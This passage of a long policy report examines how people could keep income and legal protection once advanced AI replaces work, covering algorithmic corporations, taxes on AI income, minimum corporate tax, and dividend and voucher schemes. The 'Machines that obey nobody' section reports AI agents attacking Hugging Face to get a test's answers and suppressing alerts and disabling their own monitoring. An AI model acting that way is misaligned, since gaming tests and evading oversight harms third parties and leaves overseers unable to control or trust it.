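In *How to Count AIs*, Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel propose a more limited arrangement, the "algorithmic corporation". AIs would run such a company, but identifiable people would own it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be taken to court. It would act through a secure digital certificate, so courts could tell which company had done what. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of a fine would give the AIs in charge a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. AIs that carelessly gave control to others with different goals would tend to lose the company's money, and badly run companies would go out of business.

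This would help states work out whom to sue when AI agents cause harm. California knew whom to sue because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. The state would have had more trouble if the 700 agents had come from several companies and some had copied themselves or disappeared. The paper predicts that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so governments would still need the power to make AI companies use such a system.

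### Laws that others can rewrite

Pessimists reply to all these proposals that a legal right protects people only while those who enforce the law, or can change it, want it to. The Cherokee, for example, won in the Supreme Court and still lost their land. AIs and their owners might keep strict property law among themselves but deny its protection to everyone else.

Henry VIII of England did something similar to the monasteries between 1536 and 1540, when his government closed about 800 religious houses and took their land with Parliament's approval. Other landowners did not panic, and many bought the land from the king. They defended the change firmly enough to keep their purchases even when his daughter Mary restored the Catholic Church in the 1550s. Most of the monks received pensions but never got their monasteries back.

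This is a problem for Hanson, because other owners protected the monks' property only as long as they saw a threat to themselves. Monasteries were easy to tell apart from gentlemen's estates, and the other owners had more to gain by joining in. "Property owned by humans who do not work" might be just as easy to single out. It would be harder if humans owned shares in the same companies as everyone else and nothing marked their shares as different. Expropriation also does harm that owners sometimes underestimate, such as making investors wary of lending to the government. But that harm matters less to owners who can make almost everything they need.

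Law can also reduce people's wealth without taking their property. Legislators could raise taxes on land that people merely live on, or let inflation shrink fixed payments, as it did for Japan's samurai. People who could still vote would have some defence against this. Hanson's retirees in Portugal cannot vote in its parliamentary elections unless they become citizens. They can move elsewhere if the laws become unfavourable, but humans might not have that option after advanced AI.

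### Machines that obey nobody

Most of these arguments assume that AI does what somebody tells it, but OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, as quoted by Xinhua, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Boone, citing California's complaint, writes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable the systems monitoring them. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

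If such behaviour continues in much stronger systems, controlling AI companies may not give a government control over AI. Anyone plotting a coup would face the same risk, since an army of machines that disobeyed its maker might also disobey a new ruler. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but not one who trusted the machines too much.

Salib and Goldstein designed their proposals partly for disobedient AI, but legal penalties work only if courts can detect the offence and collect the fine. Suppose an AI-run company could gain 100 by breaking the law and would have to pay 1,000 if a court found out. It would have a reason to obey only if it expected to lose in court more than one time in ten. OpenAI seems to have taken weeks to discover what a single agent had done to a Medicare website, even though that agent was not trying to hide a crime from a judge.

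If the law failed, a government could still cut off the power or send people to shut down the data centre, as long as its grid and police force did not rely on the AI. A government that had let the AI run both would need the AI's cooperation to switch it off.

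## Could governments tax the income that AI produces?

A government that keeps control of its territory can still collect taxes, but most of today's taxes fall on wages or on what people buy with them. With advanced AI, most income would go to the owners of machines, chips and land instead. People without jobs could live on transfers only if governments shifted taxes to these owners.

### How much revenue comes from work

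In 2023 taxes came to 33.7% of GDP in the average OECD country. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the main sources, shown here as shares of tax revenue:

| | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Taxes on goods and services | Company income tax | Property taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 23.7% | 25.5% | 31.2% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| United States | 40.0% | 23.5% | 16.6% | 8.6% | 11.3% |
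| Britain | 30.2% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Germany | 26.4% | 38.4% | 26.7% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Ireland | 31.1% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 21.5% | 4.6% |
| Chile | 9.3% | 5.6% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 6.5% |

Personal income tax also falls on pensions, dividends and business income. *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) separates these sources for 29 countries. Its figures imply that wages supply about 70% of personal income tax revenue and capital about 6%. Income tax on wages and social security contributions together make up roughly 42% of an average country's tax revenue. Much of the revenue from taxes on goods and services also depends on pay, because most households spend what they earn.

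Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has worked out what a smaller wage share would cost. In one scenario in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2026), wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76, profits take their place, and GDP is no higher than in the main forecast. The government collects 46% of wages on average but only 27% of profits, so it loses about:

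20% of GDP × (46% − 27%) = 3.8% of GDP

That is a tenth of British tax revenue, spread over 45 years, which a government could probably cope with. But the calculation assumes that Britain can tax all the extra profits and leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. The OBR lists both as further risks.

### What it would take to replace wages

To see how much those two risks matter, suppose income per head is 100, of which 60 is wages, and the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. AI then doubles income and cuts the wage share to 10%.

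| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 27 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 33 |
| Revenue as a share of income | 24% | 16.5% |

The government has more money than before, although its share of the economy has shrunk. It can cover its old spending with 9 left over, but people have lost 40 in wages. Keeping the old spending and replacing those wages would cost 64. The wage tax still raises 6, so the other 58 would have to come from a tax of about 32% on the 180 of capital income. Owners would then pay roughly the rate that workers pay now. If half the capital income were abroad and couldn't be taxed, the rate on the rest would have to be about 64%.

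Faster growth would make the task easier. If income rose tenfold, to 1,000, and wages fell to 10, a capital tax of just over 7% would cover the old public spending and replace the lost wages. But people might want to keep their old share of a richer economy, not just their old standard of living. In the economy of 200, restoring both wages and public spending to their former shares would take a 79% capital tax.

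Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar divide when they model the transition. In their model, the workers who build AI gain most and are taxed to compensate the workers AI replaces. The tax needed to keep the replaced workers' consumption from falling rises at first and then declines as the economy grows, while the tax needed for everyone to gain equally keeps rising.

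The rates in the example are invented, but most governments do tax capital more lightly than labour. *The taxation of labour vs. capital income* reports that dividends and capital gains are generally taxed at lower rates than wages, although the gap is smaller after counting the taxes that companies pay. Dorrell cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes add about 25% to the cost of employing someone and only 5% to the cost of software or equipment. So part of the shortfall comes from a policy that governments could change.

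### From taxing wages to taxing spending

Higher taxes on wages would not fill the gap. People work less when they keep less of their pay, so there is a limit to what a government can collect, however high it sets the rate. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate it as:

largest possible wage-tax revenue, as a share of output = labour share / (1 + e × labour share)

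Here e measures how much people cut back on work when their take-home pay falls. If e is 0.5, a country with a labour share of 60% could collect up to 46% of output in tax. If the labour share were 10%, it could collect at most 9.5% of output, and that would require a tax rate of 95%.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption next, and capital in general only later, because a steady tax on consumption does not discourage investment. Suppose an owner has 100 and can earn 10% by investing it for a year. With a 25% sales tax, the owner can buy goods worth 80 today or 88 next year, so waiting still brings 10% more. A 50% tax on capital income would take 5 of the 10 earned, so waiting would bring only 5% more. The sales tax also reaches wealth that people already own, because they pay it whenever they spend that wealth.

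Poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so a consumption tax by itself burdens them more. Paying the revenue back in equal amounts to every household can reverse this. If one household spends 20 before tax and another spends 400, a 25% tax collects 5 from the first and 100 from the second. Sharing the 105 equally gives each 52.50, which leaves the poorer household 47.50 better off.

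Tax rates would have to be high. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of 37.5% to replace all its present taxes, before paying anything extra to the jobless. High rates encourage people to avoid the tax by trading illegally or making things at home. Carvalho's imagined family, whose robots grow its food and build its houses, would hardly buy anything. Governments could respond by setting higher rates on some goods, including the materials that such a household would still have to buy.

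Tax systems have changed this much before. Weinzierl (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that governments introduced modern income taxes and value-added tax (VAT, a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production) in response to big changes in the economy, though sometimes late. VAT raised 0.7% of GDP in the average OECD country in 1965 and 6.8% in 2023. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, still has no VAT.

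### When owners stop spending

Consumption taxes raise little from people who reinvest nearly everything. Suppose the owners in the example above spend 60 of their 180 and put the rest into more machines. The government would have to take almost all of that 60 to raise 58. Taxing the spending of people who live on transfers would not help much, because the government would only be taking back money it had paid out.

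A consumption tax also wouldn't reduce the political influence of wealth that owners have not spent. A company that builds more data centres becomes more important to the government, and it can usually count lobbying as a business cost.

Korinek and Lockwood accept that consumption taxes would fail if AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, kept reinvesting most of the economy's output. Governments would then have to tax capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more today leaves fewer trees for later. In the simplest version of this analysis, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of the capital. If people are less willing to put off consumption, it is about 11%.

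Suppose the capital is worth 1,000 and would grow by 20% a year untaxed. A 4% tax on the capital at the end of each year raises 48 in the first year and leaves the capital growing by about 15% a year. An 11% tax raises 132 in the first year but slows growth to about 7%. After 14 years, the 4% tax raises more each year than the 11% tax.

This model has one government and no foreign country to move to. It also assumes that whoever controls the AI pays the tax, but a state that can't enforce its laws couldn't rely on that.

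### Taxing income that nobody needed as an incentive

Economic rents are the exception to the advice against taxing capital early. If a company would have built the same data centre for half the profit, the government can tax away the other half without losing the data centre. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax things that exist in a fixed amount, such as land, radio frequencies, satellite orbits and perhaps data that nobody can reproduce, because a tax cannot reduce their supply.

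Economists have recommended land taxes since the nineteenth century, but governments use them sparingly. Estonia comes close to the textbook ideal by taxing land but not the buildings on it, yet it gets only 0.5% of its revenue from property taxes. Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's finding that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that this share has hardly changed over time. So at present, even a very high tax on land and minerals could not replace taxes on wages.

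Monopoly profits might be a larger target, but it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking risks. Suppose ten companies each spend 10 on developing a new AI system. Nine fail and one earns 120, so investors as a group put in 100 and get back 120. The winner's profit of 110 looks like a rent. But if the government takes half of it, investors get back only 65 for the 100 they put in, and they will not invest next time.

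The government can avoid this by sharing the losses. If it pays half of every company's costs and takes half of whatever they earn, the government and the investors each put in 50 and get back 60, so the investors still make 20%. Norway's oil tax works on a similar principle. But the state would also be paying half the costs of nine failed AI companies, which a finance minister would have to justify to voters.

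Another difficulty is that if a government relied on taxing AI companies' profits, people could lose their jobs several years before the money arrived. Jackson and Kanik find that if one company has a monopoly on AI, even taking all its profits would at first raise too little to compensate the workers who lose out, though it would later raise enough. AI companies may also charge low prices at first to win customers, as Growiec and colleagues suspect they are doing now, which would reduce their early profits.

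Governments are willing to tax unusually high profits in some industries. According to the OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026), extra taxes on banks and other very profitable sectors have become more common, although many are temporary. Governments also used tax incentives to support AI, defence and research.

### Income follows the bottleneck

Growiec and colleagues expect some of these taxes to miss most of the income. In their model, income shifts towards whatever is essential to the economy and scarcest. For now that includes human thinking. Once AI can do all essential work, software will no longer be scarce, because it can be copied onto every available machine. But another copy is worth little without a chip to run it or a robot for it to control. Hardware's share of income therefore rises towards 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software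 fall towards zero.

The paper concludes that governments should tax compute and robots, or spread their ownership. According to the paper, a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, would work well at first, because so few people own the software, but would later bring in almost nothing.

This depends on what the token tax covers. A tax on the whole price of a token would still tax income from hardware, because the price includes the cost of the chips that produced it, while a tax on the software's profit would not. Software might also stay profitable if one company had the best model and refused to let others copy it.

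Hardware may not be the final bottleneck either. The model leaves out land and energy. If factories could make chips faster than anyone could find sites and electricity for them, then by the same reasoning income would go to landowners and power companies, and land taxes would raise much more than they could now. A government cannot know in advance which input will be scarcest, so it has good reason to tax rents wherever they appear instead of taxing only one input.

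Korinek and Lockwood's advice differs from this mainly because Growiec and colleagues compare how far each tax would narrow the gap between incomes, without modelling how owners would react. Those reactions could be expensive. Dorrell reports International Monetary Fund modelling of a 15% tax on capital income in Britain, in which households lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised, although many were still better off overall. But the model describes Britain as it adopts AI. Once wages no longer depended on investment, jobless people would lose less from slower growth, as long as the government kept paying them.

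### Profits, chips, tokens, robots, land or wealth

| Tax on | What owners pay on | How they could avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | What is left after costs | Report profits in a low-tax country | Small if the tax falls only on rents |
| Compute | Chips or data centres | Build abroad | Discourages new data centres |
| Tokens | Output of AI models | Run models privately or abroad | Small if only final customers pay |
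| Robots | Each machine or its capacity | Design machines that fall outside the legal definition | Discourages automation |
| Land | Value of the site without buildings | Press for a low valuation | Almost none |
| Wealth | Everything a person owns, minus debts | Move abroad, or hide or undervalue assets | Discourages saving |

Chips would be among the easiest of these to count. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and American export rules already classify chips by their processing power. Korinek and Lockwood still oppose a compute tax as long as people consume most of what is produced, because it would slow the growth that funds everything else.

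*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes that countries cap the number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies would have to pay before they built anything. But a country that capped production while its rivals did not would fall behind, so the plan needs an international agreement.

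Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens or robot services only when the final customer buys them. A parent who pays for an AI tutor would pay the tax, while a bakery that uses AI to do its accounts would not. If the bakery had to pay, it might stick with a worse method of bookkeeping. If it used AI anyway, its customers would pay tax twice, once in the price of the bread and again at the till.

Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that a robot that replaces a worker earning $50,000 should be taxed about as much as the worker was, as Dorrell recalls. Tax officials would have trouble deciding which machines had replaced whom, since dishwashers and spreadsheets also do work that people once did. A robot tax might encourage companies to invent machines that help workers instead of replacing them. But Korinek and Lockwood note that this works only while human labour is still valuable, so the case for a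 robot tax is strongest before advanced AI arrives.

A wealth tax can reach founders who get rich from rising shares they never sell. But it falls more heavily on ordinary savings than on rents. A yearly tax of 2% takes half the return from an investment that earns 4%, but only a twentieth of the return from one that earns 40%.

Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek is an unpaid member of the economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company. This matters because advice to delay compute taxes suits AI companies. They say Anthropic had no influence on the paper, and their argument is standard in the economics of taxation.

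### How far owners can move income out of reach

Companies can often avoid tax without moving any machines. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinational companies shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries into tax havens. A company can do this by assigning its patents or software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the company's other subsidiaries for using them. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because a few multinationals had moved such assets there. AI companies could assign their trained models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country just as easily.

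Competition for these companies has pushed tax rates down. The average company tax rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019 and has changed little since, according to OECD data summarised by the tax news service RegFollower. Despite the lower rates, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* reports that company taxes grew from 12.3% of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, on average across 135 countries and territories. But multinationals paid nearly half of all company tax in 2022, so much of this money comes from the companies best able to shift their profits.

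Owners can also build their next data centre abroad, and they face that choice often because AI chips wear out or become obsolete within several years. A government that raised taxes sharply might collect a lot of revenue for a few years before the industry shrank.

Countries have more success when they act together. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland feared losing foreign investment, so it fought the order alongside Apple, but in 2024 the European Union's highest court made Apple pay.

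### A minimum tax with an American exception

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with revenues of at least €750 million. It works country by country. If a company books a profit of 100 somewhere that taxes it at 5%, other countries can make sure that it pays roughly another 10:

1. The country where the company booked the profit has the first chance to collect the extra tax.
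2. If that country does not, the company's home country can collect it.
3. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

Dozens of countries have enacted the rules, including the members of the European Union, Britain and Japan. But the Trump administration rejected the deal in January 2025. That spring, Congress drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, then dropped it after the other G7 governments agreed to an exemption. In January 2026, more than 140 countries agreed not to apply the second and third steps to companies based in the United States.

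The exemption is a smaller loss than it sounds. American companies still owe an American minimum tax on their foreign profits, generally at a slightly lower rate. The first step also still applies to them, and even some former tax havens now use it. It matters more that the country with most of the leading AI companies could make other governments change the rules by threatening their investors.

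The minimum tax also exempts some profit, eventually an amount equal to 5% of a company's local payroll plus 5% of the value of its local buildings and equipment. A company with data centres worth $100 billion in one country could exempt $5 billion of profit a year. This exemption resembles Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax rents but spare the ordinary return on investment. It lets governments keep competing for data centres by offering low taxes.

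Even without exceptions, 15% is less than half the rate needed in the worked example. The minimum makes shifting profits less attractive, but a country that wanted to charge 32% would still be competing with countries that charge 15%.

### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax, and many collect little tax of any kind. In 2024, taxes were 19.7% of GDP in Asia and the Pacific and 21.7% in Latin America and the Caribbean, while in Africa they were 16.1% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026).

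Poorer countries' taxes already depend less directly on wages than those of rich countries. According to RegFollower, taxes on goods and services provide 49.2% of revenue in Latin America and the Caribbean, while personal income tax provides only 9.6%. In Africa, company taxes provide about 21%, according to Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century*. Twelve countries and territories, including Nigeria, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, get more than 40% of their revenue from company tax, and most of them produce oil, gas or minerals. Some would gain if building chips and robots made their minerals more valuable.

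A country that sells mainly its people's work would be in more trouble. If AI took over the Philippines' call centres, foreign customers would stop paying Filipino workers. Income tax revenue would fall, and so would VAT revenue, because those workers would spend less. In Growiec and colleagues' equations, income that goes to foreign shareholders has the same effect on the local population as income that AI systems keep. The country might even look more equal in official statistics, because the people who gained most would live elsewhere.

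Such countries can charge VAT on AI services from abroad, and the OECD reports that governments are extending VAT to more foreign suppliers of digital services. The tax is fairly easy to collect, but local customers bear much of the cost, and a foreign company's profits may hardly change. Some governments have instead taxed technology companies' local revenue. Britain's 2% tax on search engines, social media and online marketplaces raises about £800 million a year. Canada abandoned a similar tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A smaller economy would find such pressure even harder to resist.

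Governments did design a way to share such profits between countries. Alongside the minimum tax, they drafted a treaty covering multinationals with revenues above €20 billion. Countries where a company had customers could tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of revenue:

profit to share out = 25% × (profit − 10% × revenue)

An AI company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion would have $7.5 billion to share out among countries. A country where the company made 1% of its sales could tax $75 million of that, and at a rate of 25% it would collect about $19 million. For a country of 50 million people, that is less than 40 cents each. If the company grew a hundredfold, the tax would come to about $38 each, a useful addition to a poor country's budget but far too little to replace wages.

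The treaty never opened for signature, and it could not take effect in practice without the United States. Governments are now negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, with a separate agreement on taxing services sold across borders, and hope to finish in 2027. The United States withdrew from those talks in February 2025.

A country could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does, but poor countries have little to invest and would otherwise depend on the generosity of richer ones. In 2024 rich donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid, while OECD countries spent around a fifth of GDP on social programmes at home. People in a country without AI companies could keep full control of their own government and still have no vote in the countries that receive the AI income.

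## In what form could the money reach people, and which forms last?

A government that managed to tax AI income or buy part of the AI industry would still have to decide how to share the proceeds. It could send everyone cash, run free services or hand out shares. Two people with the same income would be in very different positions if one owned its source and the other depended on a yearly vote in parliament.

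### From gifts to off switches

Trammell and Ho put the main proposals in order of how much control each would give people over the capital that produces the income:

1. With philanthropy, the owners of machines give money away because they choose to.
2. With a universal basic income (UBI), people get cash from the state but influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it.
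3. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can vote at shareholder meetings, and it collects dividends even from companies that move abroad.
4. With universal basic capital (UBC), each person owns income-earning assets such as shares, and receives the dividends directly.
5. In the most extreme version, each person also owns actual equipment, fitted with a device that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it.

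Universal basic services would add free housing and food to the free schooling and health care that many states already provide. They are hard to place in this order because they concern what people receive, not who owns the capital. A state could pay for them with taxes or, as Norway partly does, with a wealth fund.

The order is also only approximate. A wealth fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of scattered shareholders would have. Some shares also carry few votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has roughly 60% of the votes, so a government could give the public most of the shares in such a company without giving the public control.

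Growiec and colleagues point out that a universal basic income (UBI) that shares out the revenue from a 100% tax on capital income equally would give people the same incomes as universal basic capital (UBC), which shares out all capital equally. But the tax would leave a small group of owners in place, with good reason to hide their income, move it abroad, and lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than profits.

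### Why control might matter more than the amount

A large payment that is likely to stop can be worth less than a small one that is secure. If the risk is the same every year, then roughly:

expected total = yearly payment ÷ yearly chance that payments end for good

A UBI of $40,000 a year with a 5% yearly chance of ending would pay an expected $800,000 in total. A dividend of $20,000 a year with a 1% yearly chance of ending would pay an expected $2 million, although much of that would go to the recipient's heirs. Nobody knows the real chances, but people who worry about UBI think the risk of it ending is high. A UBI would last only if the state kept supporting people it did not need and companies kept obeying the state.

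Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because taxation already depends on similar cooperation. When one rich person evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make that person pay. In principle, the owners of robots could similarly enforce charity by refusing to deal with anyone who did not give. But a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end that arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

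### A switch in place of a strike

Once people have no work to withhold, switches would give them a substitute for the strike. Unlike a shareholder whose dividend stops, someone with a switch would not have to persuade a court to act.

Suppose a thousand people each own one of the thousand machines that supply a city's electricity, and the grid fails if more than 50 stop. One owner would achieve nothing, but 51 could force the government to negotiate. So could 51 extremists, or a hacker with 51 stolen codes. A blackout would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Requiring half the owners to agree to a shutdown would stop the 51 extremists from causing a blackout, but a government could then prevent any shutdown by frightening enough owners.

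Designers would also have to decide what a machine does when it receives no signal. If it keeps running, a government can defeat the strike by jamming the signals. If it stops, a network failure could black out the city. The government might also build spare machines without switches. The owners would lose their own income during a stoppage, as strikers do now, so people without savings could not strike for long.

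Trammell and Ho acknowledge that switches on critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous, and use them mainly to show how far control could go. A safer version might cover only machines that make luxuries or train new AI models, so that a stoppage would cost money without cutting off anyone's water. But it would put less pressure on a government prepared to wait.

### Why not give people cash and let them buy shares?

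Anyone with a UBI could use it to buy shares, so a state that instead hands out shares and forbids people to sell them is being paternalistic. A parent with a sick child, for example, may need money now far more than a dividend for life.

Trammell and Ho suggest several replies. People used to earning a living may save too little for a world in which they cannot. A large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot. Owning shares may also protect other people, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership protected a gun owner's neighbours from an oppressive state. If widely held shares stop a few people from dominating politics, everyone who sells makes the others slightly less safe and has no reason to take that into account.

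The argument about protecting others is the most persuasive, because it doesn't assume that people are bad at managing their own money. But it justifies a ban on sales only if the shares carry real control.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend for more than 40 years. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) recounts the dividend's history. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Permanent Fund. Politicians cannot spend the fund's capital without another amendment. The legislature first planned to pay more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck down that plan. In 1982 the state paid every eligible resident $1,000.

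State law sets out a formula for the dividend:

dividend = half of 21% of the fund's net income over five years ÷ number of eligible people

If the fund earned $20 billion in five years, 21% would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, shared among 600,000 people, would be $3,500 each.

In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for dividends, cutting it from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Each person got $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law sent the money to residents automatically. The court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend every year and that the governor can veto it, as with other spending, so the state constitution protects the fund but not the payments from it.

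In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans qualified for a $1,000 dividend plus $200 towards energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but that was worth well over $3,000 at today's prices. *The Friday column* (Keithley, 2026) estimates that the formula would have paid about $3,900 in 2026. Keithley campaigns for full dividends, but the governor's budget proposal had a similar figure, $3,800. The Juneau Independent reports that paying that much would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion.

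Alaskans disliked the dividend cuts. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters had opposed using the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who promised full dividends, but the legislature kept paying less.

The cuts may have succeeded partly because the dividend had always varied. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that it fell from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012, when the state was still following the formula, so the later, reduced dividend of $1,022 did not look unusually low.

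Another reason for the cut is that the main alternative was a tax, and Alaska has no personal income tax. In 2026 a family of four got a dividend of $4,800 instead of about $15,600, so it lost about $10,800 whether it earned $40,000 or $400,000. A 3% income tax would have cost the poorer family $1,200 and the richer one $12,000, so richer families had reason to prefer the cut. The owners of AI would have the same reason in any country that had to choose between taxing them and reducing a dividend.

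Still, the dividend has proved hard to abolish. Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed replacing it with a single payment of $10,000 per person (Stone, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*, 2026). He argued that about two years of full dividends would end the programme anyway (KMXT, *Interview with Bill Walker, a 2026 gubernatorial candidate*, 2026). He was not among the four candidates in November's election (Bickerton, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*, 2026). Dunleavy's fiscal plan would put a revised formula into the constitution (Office of the Alaska Governor, *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation*), but the legislature still chose the dividend's amount in 2026.

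### Iran's cash payments

Iran came closer than any other large country to a universal basic income, almost by accident. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) describes how the government used to keep petrol at about 10 US cents a litre. By official estimates, 70% of the benefit from such subsidies went to 30% of the population, mostly in the cities. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, bread and other basics, and began paying households 455,000 rials a month per person, then worth about $45.

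The payments came to 28% of household income for a family of four with a median income, and covered about 80% of spending for the poorest tenth of rural households. *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran* (Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri, 2019) estimates that about 12% of Iranians were poor in 2011–12, and that 22% would have been poor without the payments.

Karshenas and Tabatabai cite a cost of 6.1% of GDP in the first year, while Enami and colleagues' budget figures show only 2.95%. The higher figure is more plausible, since paying $45 a month to 75 million people would cost about $40 billion a year, or nearly 7% of the GDP that Enami and colleagues report.

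Iran's governments repeatedly struggled to exclude people from cash payments. Before the payments began, officials sorted households into three income groups and planned to pay the richest nothing, but so many people objected that the government decided to pay everyone. In 2016 parliament passed a law that would have meant dropping 24 million recipients. The government removed only about 5 million and restored 1.5 million of them after complaints. In 2018, after unrest in about a hundred cities, it quietly abandoned another plan to exclude millions.

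Politicians could not end Iran's cash payment, but inflation eroded it. The payment was still 455,000 rials eight years after it began. It had lost about 70% of its purchasing power by 2017, and by the end of 2018, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement and the currency had collapsed, it was worth less than $5 at the unofficial exchange rate. Karshenas and Tabatabai conclude that such a scheme is very hard to stop, but that a government can let it dwindle if nobody established it as a citizen's right.

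Iran's government has since turned to other kinds of help. Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) reports that the government was preparing larger food coupons in October 2026, while an American blockade was hurting the economy.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia gave its people a claim to property instead of an income. From October 1992, every citizen, including children, could pay a small fee to collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and nearly all did. They could exchange it for shares in companies the government was privatising, put it into an investment fund, or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two cars.

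Many people sold their vouchers immediately. Prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, destroying families' savings, so people needed cash more than a share in a factory that might never pay a dividend. By spring 1993 a voucher sold for only a few dollars, and buyers with money could collect thousands of them and bid for whole companies.

People who kept their vouchers had little idea what to do with them, because few companies published reliable accounts and hardly anyone had ever owned a share. Hundreds of investment funds took in roughly a third of all vouchers, and many of those funds collapsed or disappeared.

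Insiders had the biggest advantage. In about three-quarters of the companies, managers and workers chose an option that let them buy 51% of the voting shares cheaply before outsiders could bid. Workers got many of these shares, but managers ran the shareholder meetings, often kept the shareholder register, and could threaten the jobs of workers who sold to outsiders or voted against management.

The vouchers were only one cause of concentrated ownership. In 1995 the Russian government gave well-connected bankers stakes in some of its most valuable oil and metals companies as security for loans that it did not repay. The World Bank estimated that by the early 2000s about two dozen business groups accounted for more than a third of Russia's industrial sales.

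### Shares that people cannot sell

Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer UBC holdings or accumulate more than their own, because the scheme would otherwise stop reducing inequality. Russia's experience supports them, but Czechoslovakia's shows that a ban on selling vouchers is not enough. Czechoslovaks could not sell the voucher points they received in 1992, so most people handed them to investment funds in return for fund shares. Some fund managers then moved the companies' assets into businesses of their own. The public still owned the funds but had no practical way to supervise the managers who voted on its behalf.

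Alaska Native corporations, which are separate from the state's dividend, are a more encouraging example. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims partly by giving about 80,000 people shares in new corporations that would own land and run businesses. It banned sales of the shares for 20 years, and later extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Shareholders elect the directors, and Alaska Natives still own the corporations more than 50 years later.

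Those corporations were far smaller than a national scheme would be, and their shareholders often had family and community ties that helped them watch the directors. Congress also gave shares only to people who were alive in December 1971. People born later had to inherit shares or hope their corporation would vote to issue more. A lasting UBC scheme would need a rule for newborns, such as returning each person's shares to a common pool at death.

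### Cuts that nobody has to announce

Having many recipients protected these schemes from abolition but did much less to stop the payments from losing value. Iranians resisted being removed from the list of recipients while inflation reduced what the payments could buy. British pensions had similarly fallen behind wages under Margaret Thatcher.

Linking a UBI to prices would have prevented most of the loss in Iran, but it would not give people a share of growth. If a UBI began at 20% of GDP and rose only with prices while the economy grew by 10% a year, it would fall to 3% of GDP after 20 years. A link to GDP or capital income would prevent that. UBC has such a link built in because dividends tend to rise with company earnings, though recipients would also bear the losses in bad years.

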